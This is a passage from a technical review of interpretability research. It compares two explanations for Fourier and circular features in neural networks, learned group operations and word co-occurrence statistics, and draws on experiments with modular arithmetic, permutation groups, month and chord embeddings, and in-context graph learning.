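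| Amplitudes | About equal across frequencies in a wide network | Fixed by the kernel; a smooth kernel makes fast waves weaker |
| Phase alignment | The two input phases add up to the output phase | No prediction |
| Removing pair counts | No effect, because the counts are already even | The circle disappears, unless other words supply the same information |
| Relabelling by a unit | The probabilities of the frequencies don't change | The strongest frequency changes unless the kernel is unaffected |

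A wide network with one layer of neurons usually contains every frequency, so comparing its full set of frequencies across runs with different seeds will show no variation. McCracken and colleagues found far fewer frequencies in networks with trainable embeddings or more layers, with the number growing roughly as the logarithm of n. Their theorem implies that for n = 113, six random frequencies are enough to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer scores 6 and every wrong answer scores less than 5.4. If two runs each kept six of the 56 possible frequencies, the relabelling argument predicts that they would share 0.64 on average, while the co-occurrence explanation predicts that they would share all six.

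The choice of encoding can reverse this result. Marchetti and colleagues showed that a network trained on a group operation learns the strongest frequencies in its input encoding first. If every run started from the same structured embeddings, the runs could agree on their frequencies even though the task was pure addition. Conversely, if a co-occurrence kernel has ties, runs could disagree even though their frequencies come from co-occurrence statistics, because noise then determines which waves remain after compression.

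Amplitudes depend on the network's width. In a small network, one frequency may have three neurons and another none, so a single run can produce a steep spectrum by chance. Averaging over runs should flatten it. A structured encoding can also mislead us, because it can give low frequencies the same advantage they have in text.

The phase alignment test is better evidence of whether a network uses its Fourier features than of how they arose. The phases would also align if a language model learned its circle of months from word counts and only later began using it to add. Failing to find alignment is also ambiguous, because a network can add without using the circle, as Llama-3.1-8B does when it adds month numbers in decimal.

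**Removing pair counts.** The circle of months survives when Karkada and colleagues remove the co-occurrences between months. Seasonal words can still place the months in order, so this result does not favour the group-operation explanation. Deleting every sentence that contains two months would also delete sentences such as "October is four months after June". If the circle survived that deletion, such sentences would not be necessary for it.

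The relabelling test requires the numbers to be interchangeable before training. A pretrained language model already has different embeddings for 3 and 30, and encoding numbers by their decimal digits makes some pairs more similar than others. The choice of training examples can also break the symmetry. If the training set omitted all sums that wrap past n, multiplying its numbers by a unit would no longer give the same set. Unequal frequencies in any of these cases wouldn't show that word co-occurrence was responsible.

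### Why non-abelian groups do not settle the matter

Both explanations predict the irreps of a non-abelian group, which include matrices as well as ordinary waves, so finding these irreps does not distinguish the explanations. Marchetti and colleagues derive them for networks trained to combine group members, and Storan and colleagues derive them for word statistics that are invariant under a group. The Bach chords are an example of the second case. Averaging their co-occurrence scores over transpositions and inversions gives a table that accounts for 82% of the variation in the original scores. The chord embeddings show the corresponding irreps, although they were built without a task that involved composing transpositions and inversions.

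The pair-count argument also applies to these groups. In any group's multiplication table, any two of a, b and ab determine the third, so every pair occurs once. A network that learns irreps from a complete table must therefore get them from the triple counts, whether or not the group is abelian.

Relabelling is less informative for some non-abelian groups. The symmetry group of the triangle has six relabellings that preserve its multiplication table. They permute the three reflections but take each irrep to an equivalent one, so they give no reason to expect any two irreps to be equally likely. We can still predict from them that training on the group will favour none of the three mirror lines within the 2 × 2 irrep. If word statistics gave one reflection a higher score than the other two, they would favour the same direction in every run. If all three reflections had the same score, the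 direction would be arbitrary under the co-occurrence explanation as well, and this comparison would not distinguish the two explanations.

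## Experiments on networks trained on group operations

Networks that learn only a group operation are small enough that researchers can read the frequencies off the weights, delete some of them, and check whether the network still computes the operation correctly.

### Five frequencies in a transformer

The main transformer that Nanda and colleagues examined in 2023 had one layer, with four attention heads (the units that pass information between symbols) and 512 ReLU neurons. It read two numbers and an equals sign and had to give the sum modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay for 40,000 passes through a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes but took around 10,000 to get the other sums right, a delay researchers call grokking.

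The embeddings contained six frequencies, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, writing ω for 2πk/113, the attention heads and neurons computed

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

and the matching formula for the sine. An attention head can supply these products because it multiplies embeddings by weights that also depend on the inputs. The output weights then turned the results into cos(ω(a + b − c)) for each possible answer c, and the network added up the five cosines. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

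A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. To check that the network relied on them, Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the scores. Deleting any of the five raised the loss sharply, while deleting any of the other 51 did no harm. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. When they repeated the test one step earlier, on the neurons, keeping only the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines halved the loss. Removing those ten raised it to 5.27, above the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

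Four more networks, differing from the first only in random seed, used other frequencies in the same way. Their losses were about 2 × 10⁻⁷ before any deletion.

| Run | Frequencies used | Loss without them | Loss without all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

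If we compare the five runs in pairs, we find three shared frequencies (31, 42 and 52). If each run had picked its frequencies at random from the 56 available, we would expect 2.8. The results rule out a fixed set of frequencies that every run learns, but five runs are too few to show that every frequency is equally likely.

The small number of frequencies also depends on how the network is trained. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never generalised. Nanda and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Most of the networks that learned addition with dropout spread their embeddings over many more frequencies. Networks that saw 10% or 20% of the pairs had not generalised after 40,000 passes, while those that saw 60% or more generalised without a delay.

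### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues asked whether networks with circular embeddings always add the way Nanda and colleagues described. They trained two transformers on 80% of the sums modulo 59, and both learned circular embeddings. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention weights so that it added the two embeddings and could not use attention to multiply.

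The Clock gives each answer the score cos(ω(a + b − c)) at each frequency. The Pizza works from the midpoint of the two points on the circle, and its score is

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The Clock algorithm requires multiplication, but the Pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

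We can therefore tell the two apart by checking whether the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (no dependence). The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary network scored 0.85. After they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%.

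The Pizza algorithm fails when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, because every such pair has its midpoint at the centre. With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and for some differences between the inputs it got none right. Using several circles avoids most of these failures, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't opposite at another. The network had also formed three extra circles at twice the frequencies of its main ones, which place numbers that are opposite on a main circle close together. These extra circles contributed little by the end of training, when removing them reduced accuracy only to 99.7%.

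Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention of intermediate strength. Weak attention led to the Pizza algorithm and strong attention to the Clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock.

The 2025 findings of McCracken and colleagues and of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are evidence against dividing these networks into two types. The disagreement is about whether differences like those Zhong and colleagues measured reflect separate methods or variants of one method.

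Many networks that learn to add have no clear circle in their embeddings. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% met the criterion that Zhong and colleagues set for circular embeddings. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The criterion is strict. Each of the first four principal components has to be almost purely one frequency, so an embedding that consists entirely of Fourier features fails if one of these components mixes two frequencies. Some of the rejected embeddings formed Lissajous-like curves, which come from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. Nanda and colleagues also found that their two-layer transformers used between three and five frequencies. The absence of a circle in a plot therefore doesn't show that a network lacks Fourier features.

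### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next in an internal state and has no attention. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Rangamani (2025) trained one with a state of 256 numbers on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The network used the tanh activation. Tanh had failed in the two-layer networks of Wang and colleagues, but a recurrent network's state need not stay near zero, where tanh has no curvature.

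This network generalised after about 4,000 passes and used six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. They were the same in the embeddings, the internal state and the output weights. The embeddings and output weights each needed only twelve directions, two per frequency, for the network to get every sum right. In other runs, networks trained on 30% to 70% of the sums used six to eight frequencies.

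Rangamani deleted the frequencies from the output weights, first one at a time and then cumulatively. With any single frequency deleted, the network still got at least 99.4% of the sums right. In the cumulative deletions, accuracy was 100% with two frequencies deleted, 87.3% with three, 28.3% with four, 6.2% with five and 0.9%, which is chance, with all six. The network can do without any one frequency because the others are enough to identify the answer. A language model might likewise be using a circle along with others even if deleting that circle did not change its accuracy. Loss is a more sensitive measure, and it rose in the transformer when Nanda and colleagues deleted a single frequency.

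### Multiplication instead of addition

Multiplication modulo a prime gives the same kind of test as XOR. Its table for the non-zero numbers also has uniform pair counts, but if the waves come from the operation, a network that learned to multiply should have a different basis from one that learned to add.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers trained to multiply used all the ordinary frequencies equally, which seemed to show that multiplication produces no simple basis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 and attributes this apparent lack of structure to the choice of basis.

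Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, and the exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 112. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, and their product leaves a remainder of 2, which is 3¹². The characters of the multiplicative group are therefore waves in the exponent. By a standard result on Gauss sums, each of these waves except the constant one contains all the non-zero ordinary frequencies in equal strength, which would account for the earlier finding. The network multiplied by adding discrete logarithms. In terms of exponents, its embedding had only a few frequencies, and its neurons fell into groups by frequency.

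### Irreps or cosets

Two teams examined the same kind of network trained on a non-abelian group and disagreed about what it computes. The group is S5, the 120 permutations of five objects, and the network is trained to compose two of them. It has separate weights for the first and second inputs, followed by one layer of ReLU neurons.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network uses irreps. It represents the two rearrangements a and b by matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). To score an answer c, it multiplies the result by ρ(c⁻¹) and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum, the trace, is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For a cyclic group the trace is 2cos(ω(a + b − c)), so the method of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

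Chughtai and colleagues' main network used two irreps. The sign irrep is +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the others, and the standard irrep consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Seven neurons belonged to the sign irrep, 119 belonged to the standard irrep, and two were never active. The two traces accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(ab) in the standard irrep was removed, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55. However, that part made up only 11% of the variation in the standard neurons, and Chughtai and colleagues did not explain in detail how ReLU neurons could multiply such matrices.

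In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup with 128 networks for five cards and 100 for six. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign irrep, where the matrices are just +1 and −1. In their account, the neurons detect where individual cards end up.

Two neurons can check whether card 5 ends up in position 1. The first rearrangement to act moves card 5 to some position j, and the other moves the card in some position k to position 1, so card 5 reaches position 1 only if j = k. If each position is given a value v, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, one neuron can compute ReLU(v(k) − v(j)), which is zero when the positions match. It is also zero for half of the mismatches, so the other neuron computes ReLU(v(j) − v(k)). Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of a card with a position, are enough to identify any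 rearrangement.

All the rearrangements with the same k form a coset, the set we get by combining every member of a subgroup (here, the rearrangements that leave position 1 alone) with one fixed rearrangement. For over 99% of the neurons, the input varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than it did overall. When Stander and colleagues removed the remaining neurons from the 128 five-card networks, 126 of the networks kept exactly the same accuracy.

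They also altered the networks in ways that should break or preserve the matching. Reversing the sign of one input's weights reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs for both inputs left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, as we would expect if each pair of neurons had been approximating |v(k) − v(j)|.

The last result is weaker evidence for cosets than it seems. He and colleagues made the same replacement in a network that added modulo 23, and its accuracy stayed at 100%. Because 23 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only 0, so useful cosets can't be why its accuracy didn't drop.

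The scores can't settle the dispute either. In the standard irrep, the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) equals the number of cards that ab and c put in the same position, minus one. A network that counted matching cards would therefore rank all the answers in the same order as one that multiplied matrices and took the trace.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined the two accounts. The standard irrep moves five points in four-dimensional space just as a rearrangement moves five cards. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron uses two of these points, b and b′, and a further vector u. For the inputs x and y and the answer z, its weights are

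bᵀρ(x)u, −uᵀρ(y)b′ and −bᵀρ(z)b′.

The weights are combinations of the entries of an irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Since b is one of five points, the first weight takes at most five values, each on its own coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed. In the card example, these are the five values of v. A neuron fires only when card b′ has not reached position b, and its output weight lowers the scores of the answers that would put that card there.

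This account also explains why networks learn some irreps more often than others. A second irrep also has 4 × 4 matrices, but Chughtai and colleagues found that fewer networks learned it. Wu and colleagues calculate that it needs at least ten points instead of five. With one neuron for every pair of points, it therefore needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a network's minimum accuracy without trying every input. If the explanation omits something important, the program can't guarantee much. They trained 100 networks on the five-card group. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. For roughly half, it couldn't guarantee any accuracy. Many of those networks didn't fit the pattern, either because u differed between neurons or because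 some pairs of points had no neuron.

A similar program based on cosets alone never guaranteed an accuracy above zero. Wu and colleagues accept that this may be partly due to how they turned the coset account into a proof. They also repeated the alterations by Stander and colleagues on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results went in the same direction. The alterations could have refuted the coset account, but the results Stander and colleagues got support it only weakly.

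*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves a theorem under which each neuron settles on one irrep, which strengthens the case for irreps. The theorem also implies that the neuron's input weights have the form bᵀρ(x)u for some vectors b and u, as in the networks that Wu and colleagues examined. It doesn't require b to be one of a few special points, so it doesn't explain the cosets. There is also no complete account of the ReLU networks for which the program gave no guarantee.

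### Even tables and uneven text

The pair counts in these experiments are even, apart from chance gaps in the training sets, and no other words provide indirect associations. Learning a group operation can therefore produce Fourier features without informative co-occurrence statistics. The experiments can't show how much the operation contributes when pair counts are also informative, because their design removes that information.

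The training conditions are also very different from a language model's. Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer for 40,000 passes over the same few thousand sums, while weight decay removed whatever did not help with them. A language model's embedding of "March" has to help predict many kinds of sentence, few of which involve adding months.

A more specific reason for caution is that language models place the weekdays in calendar order, which is frequency 1. By the relabelling argument, if a network learned only addition modulo 7 from bare symbols, its strongest circle would be equally likely to have frequency 1, 2 or 3. Something besides the addition table must therefore favour calendar order in language models. Pair counts could be the cause, or calendar questions that use some days and offsets more often than others.

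## Tests that measure or alter co-occurrence

If co-occurrence counts explain why models represent the months as a circle in calendar order, then how often two months appear together should depend mainly on the distance between them in the calendar, and changing those counts should change the circle. Researchers have tested this with word counts, small networks and language models, without training any model specifically on a group operation.

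### Months in Wikipedia

Storan and colleagues calculated M* scores for pairs of months from their 17-million-word extract of Wikipedia, in which each of the twelve months appears about 3,000 times. They replaced each score with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. These averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original scores, so the scores from real text come close to depending on distance alone.

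They used the averages to predict where each month should lie on the first two circles. They then rotated each predicted circle to fit the embeddings and measured the angle between each month's predicted and actual vectors. The cosine of this angle, which is 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.96. It averaged 0.35 with the month labels shuffled, which is above zero because the predicted circles can always be rotated to overlap somewhat with the embeddings.

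The word "may" appears 19,115 times in the extract, about six times as often as any other month, because it is usually a verb. Storan and colleagues kept only the uses next to a number or another month, which left 3,129 and raised the average cosine from 0.90 to 0.96.

The symmetry is imperfect. The two eigenvalues for frequency 1 should be equal, but they are 2.17 and 1.59, so the circle is about 17% longer in one direction than in the other. For frequency 2 they are 0.88 and 0.76. On average, the second circle has about two-thirds the radius of the first, which is consistent with an exponential kernel's prediction of a ratio above one-half.

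Storan and colleagues obtained these embeddings by computing the eigenvectors of the month table, without training a network. The close match therefore confirms that real counts are symmetric enough to produce near-circles, but it doesn't show whether a language model learns its circle from those counts.

### From word counts to a language model

Karkada and colleagues used a much larger table, covering the 25,000 most common words in 3.4 million Wikipedia articles. An exponential kernel fitted the scores between different months well, and the month embeddings followed the predicted curves. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the embeddings of the 365 dates also formed closed curves with the predicted frequencies.

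They then looked for the same shapes in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its representation of the last token. The months formed a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve like the one the theory predicts for a sequence with ends.

This agreement is evidence for the co-occurrence explanation, because the theory predicts the whole shape of the year curve and not just the order of the years. But the comparison can't separate the influence of ordinary sentences from that of calendar questions.

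Places where the counts break the symmetry could provide a sharper test. Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the curve for years in the word embeddings has kinks at those dates. If a language model's curve had the same kinks, that would be stronger evidence that similar counts had shaped it.

Some of Gemma's departures from the theory have other causes. Gemma processes years one digit at a time, so it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly. Karkada and colleagues also compared the theory with Gemma's representations of 48 American states. They had to set aside Gemma's strongest component, which mainly distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York, before the slowly varying patterns matched.

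Context also changes the circle. When the prompt was a single month name, "May" was out of place in every layer of the model. With the full sentence, the distortion faded in later layers. A word embedding can't make this correction because it has only one vector per word.

### Erasing the scores between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often months appear together by setting every score between two months to zero. This changed 144 of the table's 625 million entries. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order. The inner products between the month vectors came close to the erased scores.

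They describe the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table of co-occurrence counts rather than the text. Deleting the sentences would also have lowered the counts between the months and the other words in those sentences.

The model with the season as a hidden variable predicts this for an embedding of limited size. An embedding with 25,000 dimensions could have reproduced the whole table, including the zeros.

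Karkada and colleagues also found a case where the circle disappears, which is important because a theory that allowed it to survive any deletion would be hard to refute. They took the twelve months, again with zero scores between them, and added only a few other words. Adding ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which appear about equally often with every month, was not.

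Karkada and colleagues' reconstruction was very good with 100 seasonal words. Adding words chosen at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, but more slowly. Much of the vocabulary therefore carries a little information about the season.

The seasonal words were chosen for how strongly their embeddings align with the circle of months, so their success is not surprising. It still confirms that scores between months and other words can encode the order of the months without the scores between months.

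These results show that a word embedding can form the circle without direct co-occurrences between months. It also doesn't need sentences such as "October is four months after June", because the edit erased the October–June score, and words such as "four" and "after" carry little information about the season.

They don't rule out that such sentences contribute in a language model, which learns from more than pair counts. To challenge the co-occurrence explanation, we would have to remove the seasonal pattern from the rest of the text as well, train a language model on the result, and see whether it still formed the circle.

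### Autoencoders with too few dimensions

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. Prieto and colleagues used autoencoders to study when correlated features form a circle. Each input was a list f of ones and zeros recording which features were present, and the network's output was

ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

W gives each feature a vector with m coordinates, and b is a list of constants. When one of two features is present, it adds the inner product of their vectors to the other's output. Prieto and colleagues call this interference.

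They began with twelve artificial "months", which were more likely to appear together the closer they were on the cycle. The arrangement that the network learned depended on m:

| Dimensions (m) | Arrangement of the twelve features |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | Circular, following the strongest principal components |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions |
| 12 | Each feature at right angles to all the others |

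In the best linear solution with two dimensions, the inner product of two months d steps apart is (1/6)cos(2πd/12). Leaving out the constants b, January's output is only 1/6 when no other month is present, which is a poor reconstruction. It rises to 0.46 when December and February are also present. On the circle, each month's presence serves as evidence for its neighbours, which works because neighbours tend to appear together.

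With six dimensions, January and July can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If only January is present, its output is 1 and July's is −1, which ReLU turns into the correct 0. The method fails only when both are present, and opposite months rarely appear together in these data. With twelve dimensions, each month can have its own, so neither method is needed.

The sum of the squared weights is 2 for the two-dimensional circle and 12 for the pairs, so weight decay should favour arrangements that exploit correlations. Prieto and colleagues saw this in autoencoders trained on real text, where clusters of related words weakened with more dimensions but reappeared with weight decay. Their evidence on weight decay comes from these clusters, not from the circle of months.

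Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order, and those for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they appear with. When they added more dimensions, the vectors for the months moved towards right angles with each other and lost their structure, but those for the first ten Roman numerals stayed in order.

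By Proposition 1, the circle in a word embedding remains even when there are enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, because the inner products have to match the scores between months. An autoencoder, by contrast, only has to reconstruct which words were present, so the circle disappears once there are enough dimensions to store the words separately.

A language model has to predict other words, which makes it more like a word embedding. It also has few dimensions for its vocabulary. Gemma 2 2B represents 256,000 tokens in 2,304 dimensions, or about 111 tokens per dimension, compared with ten words per dimension in the WikiText autoencoder. A circle in Gemma would therefore be consistent with either version of the co-occurrence explanation.

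Prieto and colleagues also found a circle of months in a small transformer trained to list the words it had read so far. That task involves no calendar arithmetic, although the text may contain some.

### The order of frequencies in Bach's chords

For months of the year, the slowest wave is the strongest, as expected if neighbouring months appear together most often. Chords provide a test of whether the counts determine the order of the waves' strengths, because the chords that usually appear near a given chord in music are not the ones closest to it in pitch. Storan and colleagues counted which of the 24 major and minor chords occurred within three chords of each other in 371 Bach chorales, and computed embeddings from the scores.

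The table shows the three strongest planes of the embedding. We convert a frequency from semitone order to circle-of-fifths order by multiplying it by 7 modulo 12, and we treat frequencies k and 12 − k as the same circle. "Purity" is the share of the plane that belongs to the predicted irrep. A random plane would have a purity of about 0.17.

| Plane | Frequency in semitone order | Frequency in fifths order | Purity | Cosine with prediction |
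|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

In fifths order, the frequencies are 1, 2 and 3. A kernel that falls off smoothly with the distance between chords on the circle of fifths would produce this sequence. If the kernel fell off smoothly with distance in semitones, frequency 1 in semitone order would come first.

The relabelling that swaps frequencies 1 and 5 for the months also works for the chords, so the group structure can't explain why the chords' frequency 5 comes before their frequency 1, and that ranking must come from the music.

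It is harder to say which chord pairs are responsible. The strongest eigenvalue at frequency h is

λ = a + |b|,

where a is the Fourier coefficient of the scores between two major chords, and b is the coefficient of the scores between major and minor chords. Moving up a fifth, or seven semitones, leads to the same chord as moving down five. The earlier formula for twelve months therefore applies here too, and a is larger at frequency 5 than at frequency 1 if major chords a fifth apart co-occur more than those a semitone apart.

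That is the most likely cause of the ranking, since a piece in C major often moves between C, F and G and rarely uses C sharp major. But scores between major and minor chords also affect the ranking through b, so the leading frequency alone doesn't prove it.

Storan and colleagues also tested the symmetry by averaging the scores over transpositions and inversions, then using the result to predict embeddings for chorales they had not used to estimate the scores. Estimating the scores from only 12 chorales gave an average cosine of 0.89. Without the averaging, they needed about 50 chorales to do as well. The symmetry therefore captures something that holds across the music, not just in one sample.

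The circle of fifths also appears in ChordBERT, a small transformer that learned to fill in missing chords. The predicted positions matched the model's representations with a cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled labels. This match is weaker evidence that chord counts shaped the model, because Storan and colleagues estimated the kernel from ChordBERT's own representations. They also chose the layer where the frequency-5 pattern was especially strong.

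### Star names

Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich reported in 2026 that large language models place stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence shaped this sphere, the representation should also contain spherical harmonics of degree 2 and above, which vary faster across the sky.

Storan and colleagues found these patterns when they reanalysed the data, which cover 188 objects and seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components mainly contain harmonics of degree 1, and the next four mainly contain degree 2. There are four components in the first group but only three harmonics of degree 1, because the extra one mostly separates stars from constellations. Five of the seven models have the harmonics in roughly the predicted order. GPT-OSS-120B is the clearest exception, with little harmonic structure.

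Storan and colleagues tested whether text could supply this geometry. From 24 old astronomy books, they selected four in which objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together in the text, and computed embeddings for 39 objects. The cosine between the objects' embeddings and their true positions averaged 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. In Mistral Large 2, the corresponding values were 0.92 and 0.12.

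The selection makes the result from the books less impressive, because a sphere depends largely on scores correlating with positions in the sky. In the 17-million-word Wikipedia extract, that correlation is only 0.01. The result therefore shows that some writing contains the geometry, but not that most writing about stars does.

The four books contain only 131,000 words, and small samples blur the pattern. In simulations, Storan and colleagues found that 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would give a sphere as clear as the one in Mistral Large 2. A large language model could easily have been trained on that much, but it could also have learned the positions from star catalogues or descriptions of constellations. The prompts also asked how close objects are in the sky, which may have elicited the geometry.

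### Rings that exist only in the prompt

All these studies use statistics from a training corpus or a collection of music. Researchers can also put new statistics in a prompt and watch a language model's representations change without further training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a graph and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences generated from it. The sequences were random walks from neighbour to neighbour for a square grid, and random pairs of neighbouring words for a ring.

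As the prompt got longer, the words' representations took on the shape of the ring or grid. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in the sixth layer, as their meanings would suggest. By about the 26th layer they were nearly opposite each other, because they were on opposite sides of the ring.

Park and colleagues measured how well the representations fitted the graph by adding up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words. This sum, the Dirichlet energy, is the quadratic form of the graph Laplacian. If the representations minimise it without collapsing to a point or a line, their first two principal components are the slowest-varying non-constant eigenvectors of the Laplacian. For a ring, these are the cosine and sine of frequency 1. In Llama, the energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting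 valid next words.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, prove that a simplified transformer would behave in this way. They assume that the current word determines which words receive attention, each in proportion to its frequency. As the prompt grows, each word's representation converges to a fixed vector. Each layer then averages the vectors of related words, which smooths out differences between neighbours.

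Suppose, for example, that ten words form a ring and that each layer replaces a word's vector with the average of its own vector and its two neighbours' vectors. This multiplies a wave of frequency k by

(1 + 2cos(2πk/10))/3,

which is 0.87 for k = 1 and 0.54 for k = 2. After five layers, 51% of the first wave remains but only 5% of the second. The average of all the vectors does not shrink, but principal component analysis removes it, so a plot shows a ring.

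The proof does not explain why a transformer would distribute its attention this way. Yang and colleagues checked the assumption on real models and found that it accounted for more than 70% of the attention connections. They also predicted that this averaging would make models tolerate prompt errors that add fast waves, and their experiments confirmed it.

Researchers disagree about whether Llama works out the structure of the whole graph. Park and colleagues argue that it does more than copy. On a ring of 50 words, a given word has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 random draws. A model that could copy a word's neighbours after seeing it once should improve at the rate that words first appear, but Llama improved slowly at first and then faster. A model that needed to see each word twice did not fit the results either.

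*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes two later responses. Andy Arditi identified induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. These are attention heads that attend to whatever followed earlier uses of the current word. He argued that they gradually collect information about which words follow which, and that this fully explains the sudden improvement. Ransome replicated the findings and extended them to other graphs. *Belief or Circuitry?* also mentions evidence that induction heads and inference about the graph both contribute.

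The copying models that Park and colleagues rejected become perfect after one or two sightings, so rejecting them doesn't rule out a head that collects evidence gradually. The ring shape doesn't rule out such a head either, because Yang and colleagues prove that a global ring emerges even when each word is averaged only with related words.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the origin of the circle. On both accounts, the model derives the circle from which words are next to each other in the prompt, without being asked to add positions. A transformer can therefore turn pair statistics into a circle without learning a group operation for that purpose. However, this circle forms in the model's temporary representations, and training could produce a permanent circle of months in another way.

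Park and colleagues also tested a prompt that conflicts with a circle the model already has, by putting the seven weekdays on a ring in shuffled order. The first two principal components still showed the days in calendar order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model nevertheless predicted neighbours on the new ring well, so the most prominent circle was not the one that matched the task.

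The shuffled order matters in an experiment like this because a new ring that linked every second day would match the frequency-3 circle of the ordinary week, which the model might already have. Comparing the third and fourth components before and after the prompt would show whether the ring was already there.

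## Controlled training experiments on number embeddings

Numbers appear in both ordinary prose and addition problems, so a language model could learn Fourier features for them from either. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text, on altered versions of that text, and on addition problems only, then compared the models' number embeddings.

### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

Many language models have one token for each whole number from 0 to 999. Each coordinate of the embedding is a list of 1,000 values, one for each number, and a Fourier transform splits the list into waves. Adding up the power at each frequency over all the coordinates gives a spectrum, in which an unusually strong wave appears as a spike. The last digits of the numbers form a cycle, although the numbers themselves don't. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 3, 13 and 23, so it depends only on the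 last digit, which is the remainder on division by 10.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, and similar ones in other models. They also studied how GPT-2-XL adds after extra training on sums of numbers up to 260. For 15 + 93, some parts of the network raised the scores of all numbers close to 108, while others raised the scores of all numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by, say, 2, which are the even numbers. Long-period waves supplied the approximate size of the answer, and short-period waves narrowed this to the exact number.

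Fu and colleagues later found these spikes in the transformers Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in newer recurrent models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in the older word vectors GloVe and FastText. They also found them in the frequencies of the numbers themselves in text.

That list is periodic because people prefer round numbers. Woodin and colleagues (2024) cite several studies showing that round numbers are more common than other numbers of similar size. If every multiple of ten occurs twice as often as the numbers around it, this alone produces equally strong waves at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. If multiples of five are also more common than their neighbours, the waves at periods 5 and 2.5 grow, and if even numbers are more common, the wave at period 2 grows.

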